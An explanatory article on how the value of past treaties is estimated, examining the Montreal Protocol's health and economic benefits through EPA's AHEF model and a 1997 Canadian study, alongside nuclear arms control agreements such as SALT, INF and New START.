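# Retrospective cost-benefit assessments of the Montreal Protocol and nuclear arms control

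## How the value of a past treaty is estimated

A retrospective cost-benefit assessment of an international agreement estimates, some years after the agreement took effect, what it changed and what that change was worth. Governments and researchers have made such assessments of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and of several treaties that limit nuclear weapons. They report their results in very different units, from skin cancers avoided to dollars not spent on missiles. All of the assessments depend on a comparison with a hypothetical world in which the agreement never existed.

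### The agreements

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances (ODS), man-made chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that destroy ozone in the stratosphere, letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground. Governments adopted it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It has 198 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), and they have amended it five times to add chemicals and tighten the schedules. The newest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement chemicals that don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. In November 2026 the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Protocol, said that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

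The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made a series of nuclear treaties, none of which is still in force. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in 1972 to an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and in 1979 to a second agreement, SALT II, which the US Senate never approved. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also from 1972, limited each side to two sites (later one) for shooting down incoming missiles, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and collapsed in 2019. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 went further than SALT by requiring both sides to cut their long-range nuclear missiles, missile submarines and bombers. It expired in 2009.

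The United States and Russia negotiated New START in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the central limits informally. By December there were still no talks on a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders had met in Shenzhen in November and agreed only to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

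Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament. The treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years?* also counts North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, as outside the treaty.

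### From an observed outcome to an effect

An assessment starts from observable quantities, such as the tonnes of CFCs in use, the number of warheads deployed or the number of states with nuclear weapons. Even these can be hard to measure. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties to the Montreal Protocol were still discussing a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amount of this potent greenhouse gas detected in the atmosphere. On-site inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, so in the treaty's last years each side knew less about the other's forces.

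The next step is to construct the no-treaty scenario, the assumed course of events had the agreement not existed (economists usually call it the counterfactual). The effect size is the difference between that scenario and the observed outcome, in stated units. Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis, encourages agencies to forecast what the world would look like without the rule under assessment. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a research group at George Washington University, the forecast under this guidance should account for market evolution, changes in outside conditions, the effects of other regulations, and compliance with existing rules.

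Treaty assessments can be much cruder. Smith, Vodden and colleagues (1997), in *Protocole de Montréal, 1987-1997*, valued the Protocol for the Canadian environment ministry on its tenth anniversary. Their no-treaty scenario simply let consumption keep growing. For CFC solvents, they assumed growth of 5% a year until 2010 and 2% a year until 2060, which brings consumption to roughly eight times the 1987 level. They then took the difference between consumption in this scenario and under the Protocol for each year, and estimated its effects on ozone, ultraviolet radiation and, in turn, illness in populations at different latitudes. Other growth paths were possible, as they acknowledged, and some would have been slower.

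Scientists who use scenarios of this kind have been frank about them. In the 2022 international assessment of ozone depletion, they called their own case of uncontrolled growth an "extreme scenario", in a passage that appears in IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). (IGSD is the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, an advocacy group that strongly favours the Protocol.)

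Estimates of an arms control treaty's value can also be too high if they assume that a state would otherwise have built every weapon it could. By some estimates, the United States could deploy another 1,900 nuclear weapons within a decade now that New START has ended. But Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States does not have to use this opportunity, and he favoured only a modest increase. A no-treaty scenario that included all 1,900 would therefore count as prevented weapons that the United States might never have deployed.

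### One outcome, three benefits

An invented example shows this dependence. A treaty limits an industrial solvent, and global emissions of it fall from 100 kilotonnes in the year of signature to 20 kilotonnes twenty years later. Each kilotonne emitted does $2 million of damage, and avoiding it costs $1 million. The table shows the value of the treaty's effect in the twentieth year only.

| No-treaty scenario | Emissions without the treaty | Reduction due to the treaty | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
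|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions grow 3% a year | 181 kt | 161 kt | $322m | $161m | $161m |
| National laws cut most emissions anyway | 30 kt | 10 kt | $20m | $10m | $10m |
| A better substitute drives the solvent out at the same pace | 20 kt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measured outcome is 20 kilotonnes in every row. A simple before-and-after comparison, which subtracts 20 from 100 to get a reduction of 80 kilotonnes, also assumes something about emissions without the treaty, namely that they would have stayed at 100 kilotonnes for twenty years.

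The cost column changes as well, because it counts only the incremental cost, the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before. If firms would have switched anyway, the treaty did not impose the expense. So the benefit is twice the cost in both of the first two rows, even though the net benefit in the second is one-sixteenth of that in the first. A favorable ratio of benefits to costs is therefore weak evidence that a treaty had a large effect.

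### Attribution and selection

Attribution means deciding how much of an observed change the treaty caused and how much came from other things. Smith and colleagues compared the Protocol with a world that had neither the Protocol nor any similar measure, and they stated that they made no allowance for steps some countries might have taken in its place. In effect, they valued the control of ozone-depleting substances by any means and credited the treaty with all of it. Some countries had already acted, however. The United States, for example, banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Protocol.

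Another, milder comparison assumes that the Protocol arrives twenty years late, in 2007. This lowers the estimate of skin-cancer deaths avoided from about 333,500 to at most 198,000. Neither comparison is obviously the right one, but if governments would eventually have reached some agreement anyway, the comparison with a delay is closer to measuring what signing in 1987 achieved.

Arms control offers another sort of evidence, from periods when the limits were not law. No treaty in force capped long-range missiles and bombers between October 1977, when the SALT interim agreement ran out, and December 1994, when START took effect. *After New START* (2026) is therefore not quite right that the lapse of February 2026 left American and Russian strategic forces without legally binding limits for the first time since the early 1970s. For much of the earlier gap, both governments said they would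 respect the SALT ceilings, and broadly they did. The unratified text may have restrained them, or they may have had no great wish to go higher, in which case the ceilings were worth little.

Political scientists call the latter problem a selection effect, a distortion that arises because states join the treaties they would largely have obeyed anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave the classic statement of it in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accepted that states generally comply with international agreements but disputed the inference that the agreements therefore work, since governments often write treaties that require little more than they would have done without one. The bottom row of the table shows such a treaty, with perfect compliance and an effect size of zero.

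Comparing members with non-members can overstate a treaty's effect because states choose whether to join. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT and all three built nuclear weapons, but wanting the weapons was a good reason to stay out. The comparison can also understate the effect, because states outside a treaty sometimes adopt its norms. It cannot be made for the Montreal Protocol today, since practically every state is a member.

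### Money, deaths and probabilities

To compare an effect with its cost, an analyst has to express both in the same unit. Crops, fish and building materials have market prices, but deaths do not, so analysts usually use the value of a statistical life. This is the money value given to preventing one expected death, not the value of any particular person's life, and economists derive it from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life in that group.

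Some analysts do not put a money value on health effects. Smith and colleagues valued damage to fisheries, farming and materials in dollars but reported cancers and cataracts only as numbers of cases. Their total is therefore not comparable with one from a study that prices deaths, even if both are called "net benefit".

For each chemical, the cost of the Montreal Protocol was estimated by multiplying the number of kilograms replaced, taken from the no-treaty scenario, by an average cost per kilogram that covered research, new equipment and any higher running costs. For arms treaties, the money is mostly counted as a benefit, because it is what a government saved by not having to buy weapons.

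When the harm is a single catastrophe that has not happened, analysts have no cases to count and must work with probabilities. If a treaty cuts the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%, the relative risk reduction (the share of the probability removed) is 50%, and the absolute risk reduction is 0.5 percentage points. If the chance had started at 0.1%, the same 50% reduction would have removed only 0.05 percentage points. For a war that would kill 100 million people, these reductions avoid 500,000 and 50,000 expected deaths per year, respectively. Analysts therefore need the starting probability to convert a claim that a treaty "halved the risk" into lives or money.

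### Discounting

Costs and benefits seldom fall in the same year, so analysts convert them to present value with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future amounts. A benefit B that arrives in t years, at a rate r, has a present value of

B / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit of $1 billion that arrives in 80 years is divided by 1.03 to the power 80, about 10.6, which gives a present value of $94 million. At 7% the divisor is about 224 and the present value is $4.5 million, some 21 times less. If securing the benefit costs $50 million today, it is worth well over its cost at 3% but far less than its cost at 7%.

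The 2003 version of Circular A-4 advised US agencies to use both rates, 3% and 7%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, a 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and lowered the default to 2%, declining gradually to 1.1% for effects in the far future. The White House budget office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The same billion dollars is worth $205 million at a constant 2%, and $20 million at the 5% that Smith and colleagues used.

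The choice of discount rate matters far more for the Montreal Protocol than for nuclear arms control. Industry pays to replace CFCs early on, while many of the cancers avoided would have appeared decades later. Savings on a weapons programme begin within a few years, so changing the rate affects their estimated value much less.

### How much of the record is a forecast

An ex ante estimate is made before a measure takes effect, and an ex post estimate is made after it has operated. Many valuations of past treaties mix the two. The Canadian study, published in 1997, counts benefits from 1987 to 2060, so it drew on ten years of history and projected the other sixty-three. Smith and colleagues extended the period that far because they expected the ozone holes to disappear around 2060 and because the worst damage in their no-treaty scenario would have come late in the period. (They also tested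 2050 and 2070 as end dates.) Most of the benefits they counted had not yet occurred in 1997, and many still have not. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol’s Kigali Amendment 10th Anniversary* (2026) gives 2066 as the date of the ozone layer's recovery.

Such a study subtracts one projected curve from another. The no-treaty curve assumes decades of growth in chemicals that industry might have abandoned for its own reasons, and the treaty curve assumes decades of compliance. A new assessment could check the treaty curve against almost thirty years of measurements that Smith and colleagues didn't have, but later measurements can't test the no-treaty curve, which remains a guess.

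A treaty can also end before the benefits an analyst projects from it. New START allowed a single five-year extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. An analyst who had counted savings from its limits into the 2030s would now have to remove the later years or argue that the restraint will outlast the treaty.

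## Skin cancers, deaths and cataracts avoided by ozone protection

The most widely quoted figures for the benefits of the Montreal Protocol come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020) estimates that the Protocol and its amendments will prevent about 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts in the United States, compared with a world without controls on ozone-depleting substances. These totals cover the full lifetimes of everyone born between 1890 and 2100, so they extend almost to 2200.

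*Estimation of Skin and Ocular Damage Avoided in the United States* (Madronich, Lee-Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gave the same three totals in a scientific journal. It does not independently confirm them, because largely the same people, from EPA, its contractor ICF and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), produced both sets of estimates with the same model. EPA also paid for the research, as Hosansky (2021) reported for NCAR in *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits*.

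The model is the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework (AHEF), versions of which EPA has used since the 1980s. According to a former official's statement in the files of the environmental group NRDC, the health benefits in EPA's 1988 regulatory analysis of ozone protection came from AHEF.

### How the model works

AHEF makes five calculations in sequence. EPA starts with the world's yearly emissions of 16 ozone-depleting substances from 1950 to 2100, under three scenarios from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In the no-treaty scenario, which EPA labels "No Controls", emissions rise throughout the twenty-first century. In the second, countries follow the original 1987 treaty and never strengthen it. That treaty required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1998, according to EPA's *Human Health Benefits of Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2006), which describes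 an earlier version of the model. In the third, countries follow the treaty as amended and tightened by 2007.

The second calculation estimates ozone loss from emissions. Each chemical breaks down at its own rate. CFC-11, for example, has an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, so about 98% of it remains after a year. AHEF adds up the chlorine and bromine that the chemicals release in the stratosphere three years after emission, counting each bromine atom as 60 chlorine atoms. The sum is called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC).

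A straight line then connects EESC with ozone. Satellites measured how much the ozone at each latitude changed between 1980 and 1990, while EESC rose by 438 parts per trillion. EPA assumes that every further rise of 438 parts per trillion takes away the same amount again:

ozone in a given year = ozone in 1980 + (ozone change, 1980 to 1990) × (rise in EESC since 1980) / 438

The modellers do this separately for each month and latitude. They limit ozone to between 100 Dobson units and its 1980 level. One hundred Dobson units is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure. The normal value between 40 and 50 degrees north is about 350.

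The third step is to calculate the ultraviolet radiation that reaches the ground. An atmospheric model from NCAR gives its intensity at 120 wavelengths for any height of the sun and amount of ozone, and EPA weights each wavelength by the damage it does. Because researchers can't expose people to radiation to see which wavelengths cause cancer, the weights for skin cancer come from hairless mice, with a correction for human skin. The weights for cataract come from pig lenses kept alive in a laboratory. The mice developed squamous cell carcinoma, one of the two common skin cancers, and EPA uses the same weights for melanoma because nobody has measured separate ones. When EPA instead used weights derived from DNA damage, its estimate of the excess melanomas that would occur even under the strengthened treaty was 44% higher.

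In the fourth step, AHEF adds up the yearly doses from birth to age 90 for each five-year birth cohort in each US county. This gives the lifetime exposure of, say, people born around 1960 in a particular county, who lived through the whole period of ozone depletion.

The last step converts exposure into disease. The baseline is the number of cases that would have occurred if ozone had stayed at its level of 1979–1980, and the formula is

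cases in the scenario / baseline cases = 1 + BAF × (relative change in lifetime UV dose)

The biological amplification factor (BAF) is the percentage by which a disease increases when the UV dose rises by 1%. Researchers mostly derive it by comparing skin cancer rates in different places, since the disease is more common nearer the equator, where the radiation is stronger. EPA uses 2.6 for squamous cell carcinoma. For basal cell carcinoma, the other common type, the factor is 1.5 in men and 1.3 in women. For melanoma it is only 0.58 in men and 0.50 in women.

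Suppose a group of men would have had 100,000 basal cell carcinomas at 1980 ozone levels, and their lifetime UV dose rises by 1%. The formula gives 100,000 × 0.01 × 1.5 = 1,500 extra cases. The same rise would add 2,600 cases to 100,000 squamous cell carcinomas and about 585 to 100,000 melanomas. Deaths have their own baseline rates and factors. EPA repeats the calculation for every group and year, adds up the results, and subtracts the total under the treaty from the total without it.

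### The totals, and the share due to the amendments

Of the 443 million skin cancers, 432 million are keratinocyte cancers, which include basal and squamous cell cancers. These are common and seldom fatal. By EPA's numbers, about one in 540 causes death. The other 11 million are melanomas, which account for 1.5 million of the 2.3 million deaths. EPA acknowledges that the cataract figure is an upper bound, because the baseline includes three forms of cataract and only one of them, cortical cataract, has a clear link to ultraviolet radiation.

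EPA also compared the benefits of the amended treaty with those of the original and credited the difference to the amendments and adjustments.

| | Avoided by the amended treaty | Part due to the amendments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole lives of people born 1890–2100** | | | |
| Skin cancers | 443 million | 236 million | 53% |
| Skin cancer deaths | 2.3 million | 1.3 million | 57% |
| Cataracts | 63 million | 33 million | 52% |
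| **Cases between 1980 and 2100 only** | | | |
| Skin cancers | 104 million | 39 million | 38% |
| Skin cancer deaths | 550,000 | 210,000 | 38% |
| Cataracts | 15 million | 5 million | 33% |

EPA's summary and Madronich and colleagues both give 230 million as the number of skin cancers avoided by the amendments. EPA's detailed results show that this figure covers only keratinocyte cancers, and another 6 million melanomas bring the total to 236 million. The error hardly affects the amendments' share, which is 52% with the lower number.

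The amendments account for a much larger share of the benefits when the count extends beyond 2100. Under the original 1987 treaty alone, ozone would still have collapsed, but about 40 years later than with no treaty, according to EPA estimates. Most of the gain until 2100 therefore comes from the original treaty. After 2100, the amendments account for 58% of the avoided skin cancers, because the delay provided by the original treaty would have been ending by then.

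EPA had earlier attributed about 97% of the skin cancers avoided by the amendments to the London amendments of 1990, which replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out, and the remaining 3% to the Copenhagen amendments of 1992 and the Montreal adjustments of 1997. This split depends heavily on the order of the revisions. London came first and changed the projection from endless ozone loss to recovery, which left little for later revisions to add. If governments had gone straight from the 1987 text to the Copenhagen terms, Copenhagen would have received nearly all the credit. A share of 47% for the 1987 text probably undervalues the decision to sign it, because governments made the later cuts by amending that treaty.

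### When the avoided cases fall

About 77% of the avoided skin cancers, 339 million of 443 million, fall after 2100 (the upper half of the table minus the lower half). So do about three-quarters of both the avoided deaths and the avoided cataracts. This is because skin cancer and cataracts appear decades after the exposure that causes them, and because exposure keeps growing in the no-treaty scenario.

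Under the amended treaty, by contrast, ozone depletion causes little extra illness. EPA expects the excess to peak at about 24,000 basal cell carcinomas, 12,000 squamous cell carcinomas and 1,000 melanomas a year. The melanoma peak comes in 2036 and equals about 1.5% of the melanomas diagnosed annually around 2010. People born between about 1960 and 2000 have most of the extra illness. Almost all of the estimated benefit therefore comes from avoiding the illness projected in the no-treaty scenario, so the estimate's accuracy depends on that scenario.

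The estimates for the later decades are very weak. In the no-treaty scenario, summer ozone over the United States starts to fall steeply after 2065, towards an artificial floor of 100 Dobson units. EPA calls this the start of "catastrophic conditions", which it defines as the point "beyond which we have no confidence in our calculation results". Julia Lee-Taylor, one of the modellers, told Hosansky that ultraviolet radiation would have tripled by 2080 and that the health calculations "start to break down" after that date.

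At such doses the estimate also depends on the form of the equation. The straight-line formula above approximates a power law, in which disease rises with the dose raised to the power of the BAF. The two agree for a 1% change in dose, but for a lifetime dose three times the normal one, the straight line gives 6.2 times as many squamous cell carcinomas and the power law gives 17 times as many. For melanoma in men the straight line gives the higher figure, 2.2 times as many cases compared with 1.9 from the power law. Epidemiologists have no population with a tripled dose to study, so they cannot check which formula is more accurate.

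EPA published both sets of totals, explained that it kept the longer count because earlier editions had used it, and devoted an appendix to the effect of the end date. The longer count includes cancers that a calculation ending in 2100 misses. For example, a person who receives a high dose in the 2050s may develop cancer in the 2110s. The figure of 104 million is therefore incomplete, and it also includes 35 years of "catastrophic conditions", but it is much better supported than the usually quoted 443 million.

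### The "world avoided"

EPA's linear relationship between chlorine and ozone is based on a single decade of fairly small ozone losses. Applying it to a near-total collapse is a long extrapolation, and atmospheric scientists have tested the result with more elaborate models. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) used a simulation in which chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another. They let production of ozone-depleting substances grow by 3% a year and called the outcome the "world avoided".

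The simulated atmosphere had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until the early 2050s, then disappeared within a few years after the air there became cold enough for the reactions that open the Antarctic ozone hole each spring. In the northern mid-latitudes, the summer radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled by 2060.

AHEF contains none of these feedbacks. EPA's *Updating Ozone Calculations and Emissions Profiles* (2015) explains that a straight-line relationship lets analysts add up the effects of individual chemicals and compare policies quickly, while a full climate and chemistry model needs a long, expensive run for every scenario. Both methods project a collapse in about the same decades, so the collapse in AHEF is not just a product of its simple arithmetic. If emissions had grown as assumed, the ozone layer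 would have collapsed by the second half of this century.

Atmospheric models cannot show whether production would have kept growing at 3% a year, a rate that doubles it roughly every 23 years. Both no-treaty scenarios assume that the chemical industry would keep expanding for decades while the ozone layer visibly disappeared, with no government restricting sales and no customer switching to something else. The American spray-can ban of 1978 already contradicts this assumption. A country whose summer ultraviolet radiation had doubled would surely have done more. The scenarios show what the chemicals could do, but as forecasts of a world without the Protocol they overstate the damage, probably by more with each decade.

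### Other models of skin cancer

Two Dutch-led studies estimated the same benefit with different models. *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements* (Slaper et al., 1996) covered the United States and north-western Europe. It projected that skin cancer incidence would roughly quadruple by 2100 with no restrictions. Under the original Protocol, incidence would double by then and still be rising. Under the Copenhagen amendments, the increase would peak at almost 10% around the middle of this century and then decline.

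This matches the pattern in AHEF, in which the 1987 treaty postpones the collapse and the amendments prevent it, but the two models are not fully independent. Slaper's co-author Frank de Gruijl also produced the dose-response factors that EPA uses for basal and squamous cell carcinoma, and the mouse-based weights for wavelengths. Errors in these would skew both models in the same direction.

Van Dijk and colleagues (2013), in *Skin cancer risks avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, extended the work to the whole world, using ozone levels from a climate and chemistry model. They estimated that by 2030 the Protocol would be preventing two million skin cancers a year, or 14% of the cases that would otherwise occur. This is a yearly figure for a date that is now close, and it assumes four decades of unchecked growth in emissions, rather than the more than a century behind EPA's total of hundreds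 of millions. It is probably the most useful of these estimates for a reader who wants to know what the treaty has achieved so far.

Most of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from the different lengths of time they cover. The 1997 Canadian assessment stopped at 2060 and found about 333,500 skin cancer deaths avoided, far fewer than the EPA's 2.3 million for the United States alone.

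### How EPA's estimate has changed

EPA has revised AHEF several times, and the totals have changed considerably. All rows below cover people born between 1890 and 2100.

| Version | Skin cancers avoided | Deaths avoided | Cataracts avoided | Skin cancers avoided by the amendments alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 report | – | – | – | 245 million |
| Version in use before the 2015 update | 338 million | 1.86 million | 51.5 million | 155 million |
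| 2015 report | 283 million | 1.55 million | 45.6 million | 155 million |
| 2020 report | 443 million | 2.3 million | 63 million | 236 million |

The 2006 report compared successive versions of the treaty with one another and had no scenario without controls. It also left out cataracts, which earlier versions of the report had included. EPA had compared cataract rates in US states with average ultraviolet radiation and found no good correlation. State averages may have been too coarse to show one, and sunglasses further obscure any relationship. EPA restored cataracts in 2010 after obtaining dose-response data by sex and skin type. The cataract total therefore rests on a relationship that did not show up in the national data and deserves less trust than the skin cancer figures.

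In 2015 EPA's estimate of skin cancer cases avoided fell by 16%. EPA attributed this to new chemical data, which implied a smaller loss of ozone, and to a change in how it modelled the no-treaty scenario. The last column of the table suggests that the modelling change accounts for most of the decrease. The gain from the amendments hardly changed, so nearly all of the 55 million drop in cases avoided came from the comparison between the original treaty and no treaty.

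The total then rose by more than half in 2020, the largest revision on record. The chemistry had changed only slightly, and EPA attributed the increase to new census projections, which included more Americans and extended ten years further into the century. A lower population projection would have reduced the Protocol's estimated benefits, even with the same effect on ozone.

EPA's web page *Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model Estimating Ultraviolet Radiation-induced Health Effects* still listed the 2020 figures in April 2025. Those figures predate WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) and use emission scenarios from the 2010 WMO assessment.

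### Behaviour, medicine and population

In AHEF, EPA assumes that Americans will spend as much time in the sun as before, with the same clothes, sunscreen and sunglasses, and makes no allowance for earlier treatment. EPA argues that a change in habits may "cancel out" if it happens both with and without the treaty. This is true of the percentage change in disease but not of the number of cases avoided. If better sun protection halved the baseline number of skin cancers in both scenarios, the formula would multiply the same percentage by half as many cases, and the treaty's benefit would halve.

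People would also have behaved differently without the treaty. With ultraviolet radiation at double or triple its normal strength, they would have covered up, moved school sports indoors and avoided the midday sun, which would have prevented many of the cancers in EPA's no-treaty scenario. Having to avoid daylight for a lifetime would itself have been a serious harm, but a count of tumours doesn't include it. The estimate of 2.3 million deaths has a similar problem, because medicine may change how many people die of these cancers. Most of the deaths fall in the twenty-second century, but EPA estimated them using death rates from the twentieth.

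Other simplifications make the estimate too low. EPA keeps the rate of skin cancer at each age fixed at its level of the late 1990s, although it notes that rates have continued to rise. The model covers only the United States, and it leaves out skin cancer in dark-skinned people, for whom the evidence is thin. It also omits infections that become more likely when ultraviolet radiation weakens the immune system. (One omission works the other way: a thicker ozone layer may mean that people's skin makes less vitamin D.)

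The model also holds the size and racial make-up of the population constant after 2060, because there are no official projections for later years. Racial make-up affects the results because EPA has to sort a diverse population into "light-skinned" and "dark-skinned". It counts people who report Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander or mixed ancestry as light-skinned. When it counted them all as dark-skinned instead, the long count of skin cancers fell from 443 million to 377 million and the count to 2100 fell from 104 million to 88 million. The true counts are presumably somewhere in between.

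EPA checked the model against recorded cases. For the years around 2010, AHEF estimates 70,000 melanomas a year in the United States, compared with 63,000 recorded by cancer registries, and 8,200 melanoma deaths, compared with 8,800 recorded. EPA says this agreement strengthens confidence in its projections of future illness, but it does so only for the baseline rates. Under the treaty, ozone loss adds at most about 1,000 melanomas a year, so the match would be nearly as good if EPA's estimate of ozone's effect were wrong by a factor of two.

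### A test case: the extra CFC-11

The model is more reliable when both scenarios it compares stay close to observed conditions. Such a case arose in 2018, when researchers reported that atmospheric CFC-11 was declining more slowly than it should have under full compliance. A year later, another team traced an increase in emissions to eastern China.

EPA used its AHEF model to estimate the health effects of the extra emissions. If the emissions stopped at the end of 2019, they would cause about 28,700 additional skin cancers and 150 deaths in the United States by 2100. If they continued indefinitely, they would cause 134,500 skin cancers and 700 deaths and delay the ozone layer's recovery by about eight years. Most of the harm would come long after the emissions. In the first case, only 8,400 of the 28,700 cancers would appear before 2050.

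These numbers are tiny compared with 104 million, but they estimate the harm from violating a working treaty, which is a narrower and more realistic scenario. They are somewhat too low for emissions that continue late into the century, because AHEF treats the ozone layer as fully healed once chlorine returns to its 1980 level and counts no harm from CFC-11 that remains in the air after that.

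## The costs and benefits of the Montreal Protocol in money

American officials were comparing the cost of replacing CFCs with the illness avoided months before anyone signed the Protocol. In May 1987 the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a briefing paper for President Reagan's senior advisers, set the objective of a policy whose benefits outweigh its costs, and called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous". Five days earlier, Moore (1987), writing for the White House Council of Economic Advisers in *Ozone Background Paper*, had proposed using health estimates to set a lower bound on the economic benefits. One such estimate, from EPA, was that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths. Because Moore assumed that people would not change their behaviour as the radiation increased, the result would not strictly be a lower bound.

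EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the December notice proposing the American rules, came with a draft analysis of costs and benefits. The final version, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), put the Protocol's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion in 1985 dollars and its costs at about $21 billion, a ratio of roughly 170 to 1. By 1992 governments had replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, and EPA had raised its estimates to $7–32 trillion in benefits and $40–60 billion in costs. These later totals appear in Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà Vu* (1998), a critique of the treaty published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

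Nearly all of the trillions of dollars in benefits that EPA estimated come from health. In the 1992 analysis, the benefits to American farming, fisheries and materials were worth only about $56 billion at a 5% discount rate. EPA used a 2% rate, which gives far more weight to preventing cancers in the distant future.

### Whether the United States gained by acting alone

EPA also considered a case in which only the United States applied the Protocol's limits. The cost stayed at about $21 billion. The benefit fell to about $1.4 trillion because other countries would have kept damaging the ozone layer, but it was still about 65 times the cost.

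The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that this comparison explained much of the difference between American support for the Montreal Protocol and American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Countries usually hesitate to pay for a global good because each bears the whole cost of its own effort and receives only part of the benefit. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) pointed out that for the United States and some other countries, the domestic benefit of protecting the ozone layer was large enough to justify action regardless of what others did. An agreement made action even more worthwhile. The expected domestic benefits of the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, looked small to the United States compared with the costs.

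If Sunstein is right that the United States would have cut CFCs for its own sake, the usual valuations overstate the treaty's benefits, because the no-treaty scenario should include those cuts. On EPA's figures, the treaty's contribution to American welfare would then be the remaining $2.2 trillion, and less if other rich countries would also have acted alone.

But governments do not always adopt policies whose benefits exceed their costs. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 but did not restrict their other uses for another decade. American producers also much preferred an international agreement to another national ban, as Lieberman notes, so further unilateral limits would probably have met more resistance. The lawyer Daniel Magraw raised a broader objection in a response printed with a shorter version of Sunstein's article (2008). He doubted that cost-benefit analysis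 is reliable, and argued that governments may act on climate for reasons that such an analysis omits. For ozone, the White House papers of May 1987 at least show that officials were weighing costs and benefits.

### What the Canadian study counted as a cost

The main global estimate comes from a 1997 study for Environment Canada. For 1987 to 2060, Smith and colleagues put the Protocol's benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion and its costs at $235 billion, in 1997 US dollars at a 5% discount rate. The $459 billion excludes the health benefits, which they estimated as 19.1 million non-melanoma skin cancers, 1.5 million melanomas, 129 million cataracts and about 333,500 deaths avoided.

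Other accounts often get these numbers wrong. UNEP's *The road ahead* (1997) gives the economic benefits as $330 billion, a figure that isn't in the study and may come from the number of deaths. A summary from Iowa State University wrongly gives the number of cataracts as 120 million and lists the $238 billion for fisheries under farming. The study's summary gives 3.4 million skin cancers in one place and 20.6 million in its table. The larger number is the sum of the detailed results and also appears in Environment Canada's *Le bon choix au bon moment* (1997), the official brochure on the study.

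The researchers counted as costs only the extra resources used in the switch away from CFCs. They did not count higher prices for the remaining CFCs, because the seller gains what the buyer loses. Armstrong (1998) points out in *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol* that these costs also differ from the payments that rich countries make to poorer ones under the treaty.

The total for each use depends on the average extra cost of replacing a kilogram. CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, shows how the researchers found this average for developed countries. They estimated that a quarter of users saved $1.50 per kilogram by switching, another quarter switched at no cost, and the remaining half paid $3.00 more:

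0.25 × (–$1.50) + 0.25 × $0 + 0.50 × $3.00 = about $1.13 per kilogram

The results for all the chemicals were as follows.

| Chemical and use | Extra cost per kg, developed countries | Total cost worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning | $4.62 | $95.4bn |
| Methyl chloroform (a solvent) | $1.50 | $47.8bn |
| HCFCs (temporary substitutes for CFCs) | $2.89 | $33.1bn |
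| CFCs in solvents | $1.13 | $18.7bn |
| CFCs in foams | $1.48 | $17.9bn |
| Halons (fire-fighting agents) | $6.61 | $12.6bn |
| Methyl bromide (a fumigant) | $4.40 | $7.8bn |
| Carbon tetrachloride | $0.92 | $5.7bn |
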